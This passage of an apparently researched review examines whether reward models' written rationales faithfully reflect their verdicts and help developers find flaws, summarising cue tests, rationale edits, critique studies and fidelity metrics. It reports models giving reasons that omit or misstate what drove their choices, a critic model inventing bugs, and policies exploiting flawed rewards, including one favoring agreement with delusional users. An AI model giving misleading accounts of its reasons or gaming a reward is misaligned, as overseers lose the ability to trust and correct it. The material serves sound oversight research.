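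Zaman and Srivastava (2025) challenge cue tests most directly, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They first reproduced the usual result in three small models, where at least 80% of the answers that switched to the hinted option came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. They then sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, that chance was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. When the hint was in the metadata or took the form of black squares next to an answer, extra samples barely raised the chance. Zaman and Srivastava argue that much of the reasoning classified as unfaithful in cue tests is merely incomplete, since any short text leaves things out.

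That is a fair objection to calling the reasoning fabricated, but a developer who monitors a reward model by reading one rationale per verdict will still usually miss an influence that appears in only one of 16.

Detecting a mention is also hard. Zaman and Srivastava used an AI model to decide whether each chain of thought mentioned the hint. Judged against their own labels, only 36% of the mentions the model reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. Their main conclusions held when they kept only the cases without any of the hint's wording, but a study that relied on such a detector alone could be badly wrong.

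### Changing the rationale

An experimenter can also leave the input alone and alter the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They cut the reasoning short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, paraphrased the reasoning, or replaced it with dots.

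The model depended on its reasoning far more for some tasks than for others. The complete reasoning changed its answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning wasn't just the extra computing time. Paraphrasing made little difference, so the model probably wasn't hiding useful information in its choice of words. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the larger model's, perhaps because the larger model could already answer without it. These models are old, but reward models show a similar split between mathematics and ordinary chat.

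If a verdict stays the same when someone deletes the rationale, the model didn't need that text to reach it. The text could still describe the model's reasons correctly, just as a person can decide first and explain honestly afterward. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat any single test as conclusive. A verdict can also stay the same when someone inserts a mistake into the rationale, either because the model detects the mistake or because it works from the question (or, in a reward model, from the responses) rather than from the rationale.

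If the verdict does change, the model may only have reacted to strange input, and a rationale made of dots is very strange.

Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same text. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that had failed the cue test and replaced them with dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so those chains of thought passed this second test.

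They also combined the two methods to separate a cue's direct effect from its effect through the text. Applied to a reward model, let *p*(*x*, *c*) be the probability of choosing response B given input *x* and rationale *c*. Let *x′* be the input with the expert label added, and *c′* the rationale that the model writes when it sees the label. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x',c) - p(x,c), \qquad \text{effect through the rationale} = p(x,c') - p(x,c)$$

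Suppose *p*(*x*, *c*) is 20%, and adding the label while keeping the old rationale raises it to 30%. The direct effect of the label is then 10 points. If using the new rationale without the label raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the effect through the text is 40 points. The new rationale might discuss B's strengths without ever mentioning the label.

Zaman and Srivastava found effects of this kind with the professor's hint in all three small models. They conclude, correctly, that such reasoning isn't purely an after-the-fact justification. But the finding also means that a rationale can help cause a verdict and still omit where the verdict came from.

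### Predicting new verdicts

If a rationale describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will decide next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a score. A second model sees a question, the first model's answer and a slightly different question. It predicts the first model's new answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

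$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. A gain of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from other models helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model's own explanation contains some information that other models lack. But 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predicting models into getting the new answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women. It explained that it would not take active measures, but when the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

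The test depends heavily on which new questions the experimenter asks. If they are too different from the original, the predictor needs facts that the explanation never covered. If editing the original makes it incoherent, the answers may mean little. Mayne and colleagues avoided both problems by using real records, such as patient descriptions, that differed in at most two features, whereas two long responses differ in far more.

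A rationale can also help a reader predict verdicts by naming something that only correlates with the real factor. For example, detailed responses are usually long, so if a reward model prefers long responses and its rationales praise detail, a reader who trusts the rationales will predict most verdicts correctly. Only short detailed responses and long vague ones would show that the model is rewarding length rather than detail.

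### Examining activations

All of these tests examine the model from outside. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the tests measure self-consistency, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and its explanations by unrelated internal processes. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing an input shifts the probabilities of a model's answers, the model's reasoning depends on that input, and researchers can check whether the explanation reflects this.

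Researchers can instead study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Zaman and Srivastava found traces of the hint partway through the computation even when the chain of thought never mentioned it. But information can be present without affecting the verdict. To show that it affects the verdict, researchers have to either alter the activations or study them while also changing the text. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes the second approach by corrupting individual reasoning steps and tracking the internal effects.

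So far, reading a model's activations has not been a reliable way to find its reasons. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave an AI agent three tools that translate activations into words or labeled features, and asked it to predict whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behavior. None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone. Their output usually mentioned both the feature in question and the behavior, but hardly ever indicated that one caused the other.

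### Editing the response: a worked example

The most direct way to test a stated reason is to change the thing it refers to. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a model misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. They suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" had misled it. When they renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts.

Suppose a reward model scores response A 1.2 and response B 0.4, with the rationale that A won because it cites a source. Let *c* be the amount that a source adds to a score. Removing the source from A should reduce the gap to (1.2 − *c*) − 0.4, and adding an equally good source to B should reduce it to 1.2 − (0.4 + *c*). Both equal 0.8 − *c*, because either edit removes A's advantage in sources.

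If the source decided the outcome, *c* is more than 0.8 and B should win after either edit. If it was one reason among several, *c* only has to be positive. With *c* at 0.3, the gap falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the predicted probability that a person would prefer A drops from 69% to 62%, but A still wins, so an experimenter who recorded only the winner would miss the change.

| Remove the source from A | Add a source to B | Simplest reading |
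|---|---|---|
| A's score falls | B's score rises | The model rewards sources |
| A's score falls | No change | The source helped A in particular |
| No change | B's score rises | The model rewards sources, but A didn't need one |
| No change | No change | The source had no effect |

When both scores change, the factor given in the rationale did influence them, and the size of the change shows whether that factor was enough to decide the verdict. Other factors may also have contributed.

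When only A's score falls, the citation may matter only in combination with A's content. A citation can strengthen a correct claim in A without making up for a wrong one in B, in which case the rationale is faithful. But A's score may also have fallen because deleting the citation left a clumsy sentence.

When only B's score rises, the rationale describes the model's general preferences correctly but gives the wrong reason for this verdict. A's exact figures may already have made it look authoritative, or the added source may have supplied information that B was missing.

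When neither score changes, the factor named in the rationale probably had no effect. But removing the source could also have lowered A's score by 0.3 while making A shorter raised it by 0.3. Or, if the model gives only a verdict, A may have had two advantages, either of which was enough for it to win. If A still wins and the model now attributes the win to clarity in the new rationale, it may be supplying reasons for a choice it would have made anyway.

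In all four cases the edit may have changed something besides the source. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how this can mislead. They gave a reward model a film review that was full of typos and began with a vowel, and the review scored −7.6. When they asked GPT-4o to rewrite it to begin with a consonant, GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6, as if the reward model penalized opening vowels. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the opening vowel had no effect.

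An experimenter could do the same with the source by having a model remove it and then restore it, and comparing the two rewrites. This works if the rewriter makes the same incidental changes in both directions and those changes don't interact with the source. The rewrites would still differ in length, because the one with the source is longer. Experimenters can also check the rewrites directly. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has two AI models rate how minimal each edit is.

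The experimenter can control for length by adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length to B and checking whether the score moves then too. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, used this control on language models that chose between short profiles of people or films. When a model rejected a profile for lacking a fact, such as a date of death, Rastogi inserted a sentence that supplied one. In a run with three models and four options, there were 25 cases in which the model switched to the edited profile only when the added sentence was relevant, and seven in which it switched only when the sentence was irrelevant. Three other models showed no clear difference.

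Rastogi's strongest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence to a profile. With six options, in 36 cases the same sentence changed the model's choice when added to the profile the model had named but not when added to another. The reverse happened in nine cases. So B's score might rise after someone adds a source simply because B was the closest rival and any addition would have helped it.

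A reward model can also respond too little to edits in general. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit is irrelevant and change it when the edit matters. Even the judges that did well on the first requirement, scoring 0.945, scored only 0.319 on the second. If removing the source from A doesn't change its score, the experimenter should therefore try an edit that certainly ought to matter, such as replacing A's answer with a wrong one. If the score still doesn't change, the failed test suggests that the model is unresponsive and is weak evidence against this particular rationale.

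## What can people find by reading rationales that scores do not show?

A rationale can be useful even if nobody has tested whether it is faithful. When a reward model writes that a response misquotes its source, a developer can check the source. If the quotation is wrong, the developer has found a fault in the response, but to learn something about the reward model, they also have to know whether that fault affected the score. Most of the evidence that written critiques help people concerns faults in responses, not in reward models.

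### What a developer can do with the text

A developer with a log of scores can sort responses by length or topic to see which kinds score well, but has to think of each feature first. Reading the rationales can suggest features that nobody thought to measure. For example, if the phrase "confident tone" often appears as praise in judgments of medical answers, that is worth investigating.

Rationales are also long, and training produces far more of them than anyone can read. *LLM Comparator* (2024), a tool that displays LLM judges' verdicts on pairs of responses, uses a second model to condense the rationales into bullet points. If six ratings of a pair split four to two, the second model summarizes only the four rationales on the majority side. Users can still open all six, but the summary omits the dissenting reasons, which may be the most useful ones for finding errors.

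The rationale for a single verdict can show that the reward model misread an instruction, for example by criticizing "colour" as a mistake when the user asked for British spelling. It can also contain a false claim about the response, such as a complaint that a warning is missing when it is in the second paragraph. Either error gives someone grounds to contest the verdict, but correcting it may not change the outcome. If the reward model judges the pair again after someone points out the warning and still scores the response low, the supposed omission probably didn't decide the original verdict.

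Developers can look for faulty preference labels by running the reward model on its training pairs and reading its rationales where it disagrees with the annotator. The disagreement alone doesn't show who is wrong, but if the model writes that the annotator's preferred answer contains an arithmetic error, developers can check the calculation.

### From a suspicious pattern to a repair

In an invented example, a developer reads a log of 2,000 judgments, each with a request, two responses, a verdict and a rationale. One request is to explain in one sentence why bread rises. One response is a single sentence and the other is a long paragraph. The reward model chose the paragraph, with the rationale that it was "more thorough".

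The developer searches for similar cases and finds 120 requests with a length limit that only one of the two responses met. The reward model chose the response that broke the limit in 78 of them, or 65%. Of the 78 rationales for those choices, 66 described the winner as thorough, detailed or complete, and only nine mentioned the limit.

The developer now has at least three hypotheses. The reward model may miss length limits. It may detect them but give more weight to detail. Or it may simply score long text higher and have learned to call it "thorough". All three could produce the same rationales, so the developer can't tell them apart by reading alone and has to change something and run the model again.

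| Change to the 78 pairs | Longer response still wins |
|---|---|
| Repeat the length limit at the end of the request | 72 |
| Reword the extra detail without changing its length | 74 |
| Replace the extra detail with empty filler of the same length | 61 |

Repeating the limit makes little difference, so the model isn't just overlooking it. Replacing the extra detail with filler reverses 17 of the 78 verdicts, but rewording alone reverses four, so the detail itself decided perhaps 13. In most of the others, the model chose the longer response even when the extra text conveyed nothing, so "thorough" was not the real reason for its choice.

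The developer then checks the training data and finds that annotators often chose the longer response even when the request set a limit. After correcting those labels and retraining, the developer tests the model on 120 new requests, and it picks the response that breaks the limit in 25 of them. The developer also has to test requests without a limit, because a correction can go too far. This apparently happened with the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues found to penalize long-winded answers.

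If the developer had believed the rationales, the obvious fix would have been to make the reward model give thoroughness less weight. That could have discouraged useful detail without changing the model's preference for length.

The developer needed the rationales only to search for recurring praise. With a scalar model's log, the developer could still have counted how often the longer response won, made the same edits and compared the scores. Many developers would have checked for length bias anyway because it is so familiar. Rationales are more useful for finding a bias that nobody would think of, provided the rationales include it.

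### Do critiques help people find faults?

OpenAI ran two early experiments on this with models that write critiques for people to use. In the first, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*) asked paid labelers to list the faults in short summaries of stories and articles. Some labelers worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The summaries came from a model, from people doing their best, or from people who had planted a hard-to-spot fault.

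Labelers found the planted faults 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. They might also have accepted bad critiques, so the researchers had the writers of the misleading summaries check every fault that the labelers reported. The writers considered 71% of these faults valid when labelers had critiques and 73% when they didn't, so the extra faults were about as likely to be valid as the others. With critiques, labelers also criticized 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% without, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

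This is good evidence that critiques help people who are looking for faults. The evidence is much weaker for choosing between two responses, which is closer to what a reward model does. Saunders and colleagues tried that task first, treating the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the right answer. Human-written critiques made a single labeler more accurate, but the gains from model-written critiques were small and could have been chance. The researchers dropped the task because it needed too much labeling.

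They also found that their model could recognize flawed answers better than it could explain what was wrong with them. It was better at telling honest summaries from misleading ones when it directly estimated whether each summary had a fault than when it scored each summary using the best critique it wrote. Generating more critiques to choose from narrowed the gap but didn't appear likely to close it. A reward model could have the same limitation, in which case its score would contain information about quality that its rationale lacks. These were 2022 models, so the gap may be different now.

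The second experiment used a stronger critic and harder material. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. To know where the errors were, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code with or without a draft critique from CriticGPT.

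CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone, even though the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who started from a CriticGPT draft wrote more complete reviews than those who worked without one, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. Adding a person helped by removing false or trivial complaints.

CriticGPT invented bugs far more often than human reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques that raised more points caught more real bugs but also contained more imaginary ones. They built a search procedure that let them choose a critique's length, but they didn't know which balance between real and imaginary bugs would be best for training. Contractors deleted many of the invented bugs, but not all. Reviews by a person and CriticGPT together had fewer false complaints than CriticGPT's alone, but more than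 a person's alone.

The same study includes the most direct evidence that critiques expose faulty labels. The researchers had CriticGPT criticize ChatGPT training answers, most of them unrelated to code, that a human annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

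The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of reading a critique on reviewers. The 24% comes only from answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and those answers may have been worse to begin with. Nobody knew the answers' true quality, and some contractors may have accepted faults that CriticGPT invented. Even so, CriticGPT was useful for choosing which labels to recheck, and a developer could use a reward model's rationales the same way.

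### When explanations make people accept wrong answers

In those experiments, people saw criticism of a response but no overall verdict on the response. A reward model's rationale comes with a verdict, and newer studies suggest that this difference matters.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested nine ways of helping people check facts, and included a group who worked alone. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a judgment, and the researchers varied how much of this each group saw. The study focused on 280 sentences that the AI was unsure about. The AI was right about only 60.5% of them, so people had many chances to accept a wrong judgment.

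When the AI was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and judgment were correct 86% of the time, compared with 71% for people working alone. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people working alone, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Of the forms of help tested, only showing the search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or judgment significantly improved overall accuracy. People given this help were correct 79% of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they were correct 64% of the time, compared with 61.5% for people working alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

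Jain and colleagues also tried showing people an argument for each judgment. This avoided over-reliance but didn't help when the AI was right, possibly because people ignored both arguments. In a later round, after participants had practiced, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and the AI's full output, with its judgment and confidence, made them less accurate than having no help. An assistant that helps novices can therefore hinder more skilled people, which is discouraging for developers who would read rationales every day.

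A typical rationale combines reasoning with a judgment, and that combination caused over-reliance here. A tool for inspecting reward models could instead show the passages the model quoted from each response and hide its verdict until readers have reached their own. It is uncertain whether this would work, because a quotation from a response is easier to verify than a web page but may reveal less.

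Later results are similar, though sometimes weaker. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people the two likeliest answers from GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation, on questions where the model had little confidence. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 percentage points when the model's preferred answer was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance. The explanations did no measurable harm, but they didn't reliably help people catch the model's mistakes. People tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

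Explanations also affect how carefully people check answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw explanations agreed more often with both right and wrong answers, were more confident, and were less likely to ask a follow-up question. Links to sources can reduce the problem, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies in which few people opened them.

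Explanations can still help a great deal on some tasks. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with an AI's help. They scored 72.5% when they saw its answers with explanations and 48.5% when they saw only the answers. With explanations, they also recovered from the AI's errors more often, though still less than half the time. Explanations probably helped because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step against the text. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites a related argument by Fok and Weld that explanations seldom help people verify an AI's answer, and so seldom make a person and an AI perform better together than either does alone.

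By that reasoning, a rationale should help most when it points to something specific, such as line 14 of a program or a sentence that contradicts the source. Praise for clarity and depth gives the reader nothing to check, and mostly makes the score seem more considered.

An AI model that a developer uses to summarize or screen thousands of rationales is also likely to be swayed by plausible ones. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges on wrong answers. Attaching a plausible explanation to an answer made the judges about 13 percentage points less likely to reject it. Judges that had been certain an answer was wrong accepted it more than a third of the time once an explanation was added, compared with 10% of the time when the added text offered no support for the answer.

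### The comparison nobody seems to have made

To show that rationales make reward models easier to inspect, researchers would have to give some people a reward model's scores and others the same scores with rationales, then count the flaws each group finds. No published study appears to have done this. The claim that rationales help currently rests on studies of related tasks and on the fact that people can read text.

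Ye and colleagues state that adding critiques improves the interpretability of reward models, but they did not test this with users. They measured how accurately the reward models ranked responses, and they automatically evaluated the critiques for accuracy and completeness, using GPT-4's critiques as the reference. A critique could do well in the automatic evaluation without helping anyone understand why a response got its score.

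In the closest experiment, from *Evalet* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), ten practitioners each used two tools to check the work of an LLM judge. One tool showed an overall score and a written justification for each response, much like the output of a generative reward model. The other, Evalet, split each response into short passages, labeled what each passage did and rated it separately. In one example, a model explains T cells, a kind of immune cell, to a young child by saying they shoot microscopic guns. Evalet labels this as personification, which is good for engagement, and as war imagery, which is bad for a child of that age. It also groups similar passages from different responses, so users can see whether the war imagery recurs and whether the judge rates it consistently.

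The practitioners found 48% more cases in which the judge was inconsistent or disagreed with their own assessment when they used Evalet than when they used scores and justifications. With scores and justifications, they struggled to decide how far to trust the judge, and often ignored its output and read the responses themselves. Both tools included text, so the experiment can't show whether justifications are better than scores alone. It suggests that a paragraph per response is a poor format for finding a judge's errors, although ten people is a small sample.

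A convincing test would use reward models in which researchers had planted flaws, such as a preference for lists or for agreeing with the user. One group of developers would get only scores, a second would get scores and the reward model's own rationales, and a third would get scores and rationales that another model had written for the same verdicts. If the third group found as many flaws as the second, the benefit would come from having any commentary on the responses rather than from seeing the reward model's reasons. The researchers would also need to count false alarms, since a persuasive rationale could convince developers of flaws that don't exist.

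### Finding a reward's flaws in written instructions

There is better evidence that another kind of text can expose a flawed reward. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) improved a policy's system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before each request, without changing the policy's weights. One model attempts a set of tasks and gets rewards. A second model reads the attempts and rewards and proposes a new prompt, and the procedure keeps prompts that earn higher rewards. Whatever the reward encourages therefore has to appear either in the wording of the prompt or in behavior that the model already had.

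Biddulph and Carroll tried this with three deliberately flawed rewards. One rewarded the model for agreeing with a user's delusional ideas, but only if the user's history showed that they trusted AI. Prompts that led the model to exploit such flaws often described how to do so in detail. The researchers also trained the same model by ordinary reinforcement learning and examined the reasoning it wrote before each answer. Among models that often exploited the reward, the prompts revealed the strategy more consistently than that reasoning did. When the researchers had another model delete the instructions that encouraged exploitation, exploitation fell and the model scored higher on the behavior they actually wanted.

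Deleting a passage from the prompt tests whether the text matters, because the policy follows the passage as an instruction and removing it can change what the policy does. A reward model's rationale is not guaranteed to affect the score in this way. The method also works with any reward, including one from a scalar model that produces no text, because the text comes from trying to maximize the reward, not from the reward model.

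The results have limits as evidence about debugging. An AI monitor, not a developer, read most of the prompts, though it agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample of labels. In most runs the researchers explicitly told the second model to look for exploits. They studied only simple exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning. A few prompts encouraged exploitation without describing it. In two of the three settings, no prompt achieved as high a reward as reinforcement learning did, so some of the behavior the reward encouraged may never have appeared in the prompts.

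### Using human reasons to check the labels

Annotators can also write reasons, which could reveal errors in the data before anyone trains a reward model on it. In the HelpSteer3 dataset, three to five people judged each pair of responses. Each annotator graded the preference from "slightly better" to "much better" and justified it in one or two sentences (10 to 50 words) (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*).

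The filtering they describe uses the grades, not the reasons. For each pair of responses, they kept the three grades that agreed most with each other, and dropped the pair if those three were still far apart or if any annotator considered neither response valid. Agreement in the remaining data is high, at 0.89 where 1 is perfect, partly because the filter removes disagreement.

Reading the reasons could reveal errors that this filter misses. Suppose three annotators all prefer the first of two programs. One writes that it runs correctly, another that it has more comments, and the third that the second program is in the wrong language, when the user asked for that language. Their grades match, but the third annotator's rests on a mistake. Two annotators may also both write that the first response is more accurate and the second easier to follow, and then choose differently. They differ in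 taste, and discarding the pair as noise would hide that.

Anyone checking annotators' reasons would have to read them alongside the instructions the annotators were given. The HelpSteer3 guidelines, for example, told annotators to consider whether code had enough comments to be readable, so an annotator who chose a program for its comments may have been following them, even if the choice looks superficial. If a developer finds that a reward model favors heavily commented code, the annotators' reasons can show that it learned this from people who were following instructions. The developer would then have to change the guidelines, since relabeling under the same ones would produce the same preference.

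## Do reward models reach correct verdicts for the right reasons?

Annotators' reasons can also be used to check a reward model's reasons. Most benchmarks count only verdicts, so a model that picks the better response because it has bullet points scores the same as one that noticed an error in the other response. In early 2026, two groups of researchers proposed ways to distinguish these cases by comparing each rationale with reference reasons. Both found that models with about equally accurate verdicts differed greatly in how well their rationales matched the reference reasons.

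### Counting the human reasons that a model recovers

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a paper led by Alibaba's Qwen team, introduces Rationale Consistency, the share of the annotators' reasons that also appear in the model's rationale.

To compute it, the researchers first turned annotators' comments into checklists. They took 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, split evenly among coding, science, general conversation and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 divided the comments on each comparison into separate points. It kept specific complaints, merged duplicates, and discarded general praise and points on which the annotators contradicted each other. The researchers used only comparisons with three to seven points, with an average of 4.4. They read 93 of the checklists and judged them accurate.

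The model under test sees the same prompt and responses, lists five reasons in order of importance, and then gives its verdict. A second language model, the evaluator, looks for the closest match to each human reason and scores it from 0 to 1. A remark that a response is illogical scores 0 if it doesn't say where. Let *s_ij* be the score for human reason *i* and model reason *j*, and let *h_k* be the number of human reasons in comparison *k*. Over *N* comparisons,

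$$\text{Rationale Consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{h_k}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

Here π pairs human reasons with model reasons so that no reason appears in more than one pair, and the formula uses the pairing with the highest total. If a reason could appear in several pairs, a model could write "Response A ignores the instructions" and get credit for every instruction that A ignored.

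The evaluator can give partial credit. In one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash compared two pieces of fan fiction, and the annotators had three complaints about the weaker one. One was that the story confusingly gave a dragon the name of an existing character, Hinata. The model's closest remark was "Response A has a Hinata dragon", which mentions the dragon but not the problem. The evaluator gave this remark 0.25 and found no other matches, so the model scored 0.25/3, or about 8%.

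The paper's main example is a request for advertisements for a product called Tips. The user wanted the message that playing your game in advance relieves stress, and set a "count limit" of 100. The annotators preferred response B and left four complaints:

- response A never names the product;
- response A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advertisement;
- response A goes over 100 characters;
- response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

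Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, both chose B. o3 wrote that A broke the limit and never mentioned Tips, and that B dropped the "in advance" idea, matching three of the four complaints. o3-mini matched none. It praised B for its emoji, its clearly labeled options and its heading, which described the ads as under 100 characters, but it didn't check their length. If those were its real reasons, a response could have won by making the same claim above ads of any length.

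The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons, or fewer than two per comparison. Models with more accurate verdicts generally recovered more, but o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3 even though their verdicts were about equally accurate. Gemini 3 Flash also scored well below Gemini 3 Pro at similar accuracy.

A person might not score much higher than 0.4, because each checklist combines the comments of several annotators, who notice different things. In one comparison, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. The checklist for the weaker response has three points: the response makes an unsupported claim that Geoffrey Howe called himself "mesmerized", doesn't reject the user's premise, and digresses about metaphors. Going by the comments printed in the paper, the third annotator raised only the unsupported claim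 and would have scored 1/3. The researchers give no average score for people, so it is hard to say how far below human performance the models are.

The measure also averages over all comparisons, including those in which the model's verdict was wrong. In the Thatcher case, DeepSeek-R1 chose the weaker response and matched none of the complaints, which lowered its score. Rationale Consistency therefore doesn't measure how often correct verdicts come with poor reasons.

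### Do the scores depend on who does the matching?

The Alibaba researchers tried two evaluators, a fairly weak version of Qwen and the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and got almost identical scores (R² = 0.983, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also built a second test from 207 creative-writing comparisons, with different annotators. The models ranked in a similar order (rank correlation 0.85), though Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place.

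The ranking is therefore fairly stable, but two AI evaluators can agree with each other and still match reasons differently from people. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small study of human rights cases. Three AI judges and three human annotators rated how comprehensive the legal reasoning was. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the AI judges' agreement with each other was 0.41, compared with 0.09 among the humans. Each AI judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.16 to 0.33.

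That result may be too pessimistic a guide to Rationale Consistency. The human ratings were so scattered that no judge could have matched them closely, and the same AI judges agreed with people 96% to 98% of the time on the simpler task of labeling whether something occurred. Deciding whether two short complaints mean the same thing is probably closer to that simpler task. The checklists seem a more likely source of error than the matching.

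### Correct verdicts with mismatched reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures Spurious Correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose rationales fail a check by a meta-judge. The meta-judge is a second model that compares each rationale with a reference rationale.

In one illustration, a user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. Response A expresses sympathy and offers gentle advice in a bulleted list. Response B discusses the amygdala and recommends more practice. The reward model chooses A because bullets are easy to scan, while the reference rationale prefers A for its empathy. The verdict is correct, but it counts toward Spurious Correctness because the model's reason doesn't match the reference.

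The meta-judge first picks out the factors that decided the matter in the reference rationale. It then checks whether the reward model's rationale explicitly names them, and returns a pass or a fail. A rationale fails if it cites tone where the reference cites a calculation error, and also if it says only that one response is more detailed. The formula is

$$\text{Spurious Correctness} = \frac{\text{correct verdicts whose reasons fail}}{\text{all correct verdicts}}$$

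RRM-32B, the 32-billion-parameter model from *Reward Reasoning Model*, would choose the right response in 747 of 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs. The meta-judge would reject its reasons in 59.0% of those, or about 441. That leaves about 306 pairs, fewer than a third of the total, in which both the verdict and the reasons pass. Lai and colleagues call this proportion the fidelity score. The table gives their HelpSteer3 results for eight of the models they tested.

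| Model | Correct verdicts | Of these, reasons fail | Verdict and reasons pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 79.9% | 12.5% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (chat) | 75.9% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| RM-R1, Qwen version | 75.1% | 32.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RM-R1, DeepSeek version | 73.2% | 50.7% | 36.1% |
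| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

The models in this table differ in accuracy by less than seven percentage points, but their share of failed reasons ranges from 5.6% to 59.0%. The two models with the highest shares were built specifically to judge responses, so training a model to judge evidently doesn't guarantee reasons that match the reference. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better.

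Lai and colleagues also report that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen model do better on this measure when they think at length before answering. But DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse with thinking switched on in all three benchmarks they used, and its rate of failed reasons on HelpSteer3 rose from 24.9% to 29.5%.

### Two reward models with nearly equal accuracy

A high rate of failed reasons might not matter if the verdicts are still right. To test this, Lai and colleagues trained policies with two reward models, RRM-32B and the general language model Qwen3-14B, which they used as a judge. The two differed in the quality of their reasons but were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, on RewardBench 2 (a harder successor to RewardBench) and on PPE-Preference, another set of human choices.

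| Benchmark | Correct verdicts, RRM-32B | Correct verdicts, Qwen3-14B | Reasons fail, RRM-32B | Reasons fail, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Each reward model trained its own copy of one policy, Qwen3-8B. For every prompt, the reward model compared the policy's answer with one that another model had written in advance. The policy received a reward of +1 if its answer won, and −1 if its answer lost or was much longer than the other one. The length penalty kept the policy from winning through length alone.

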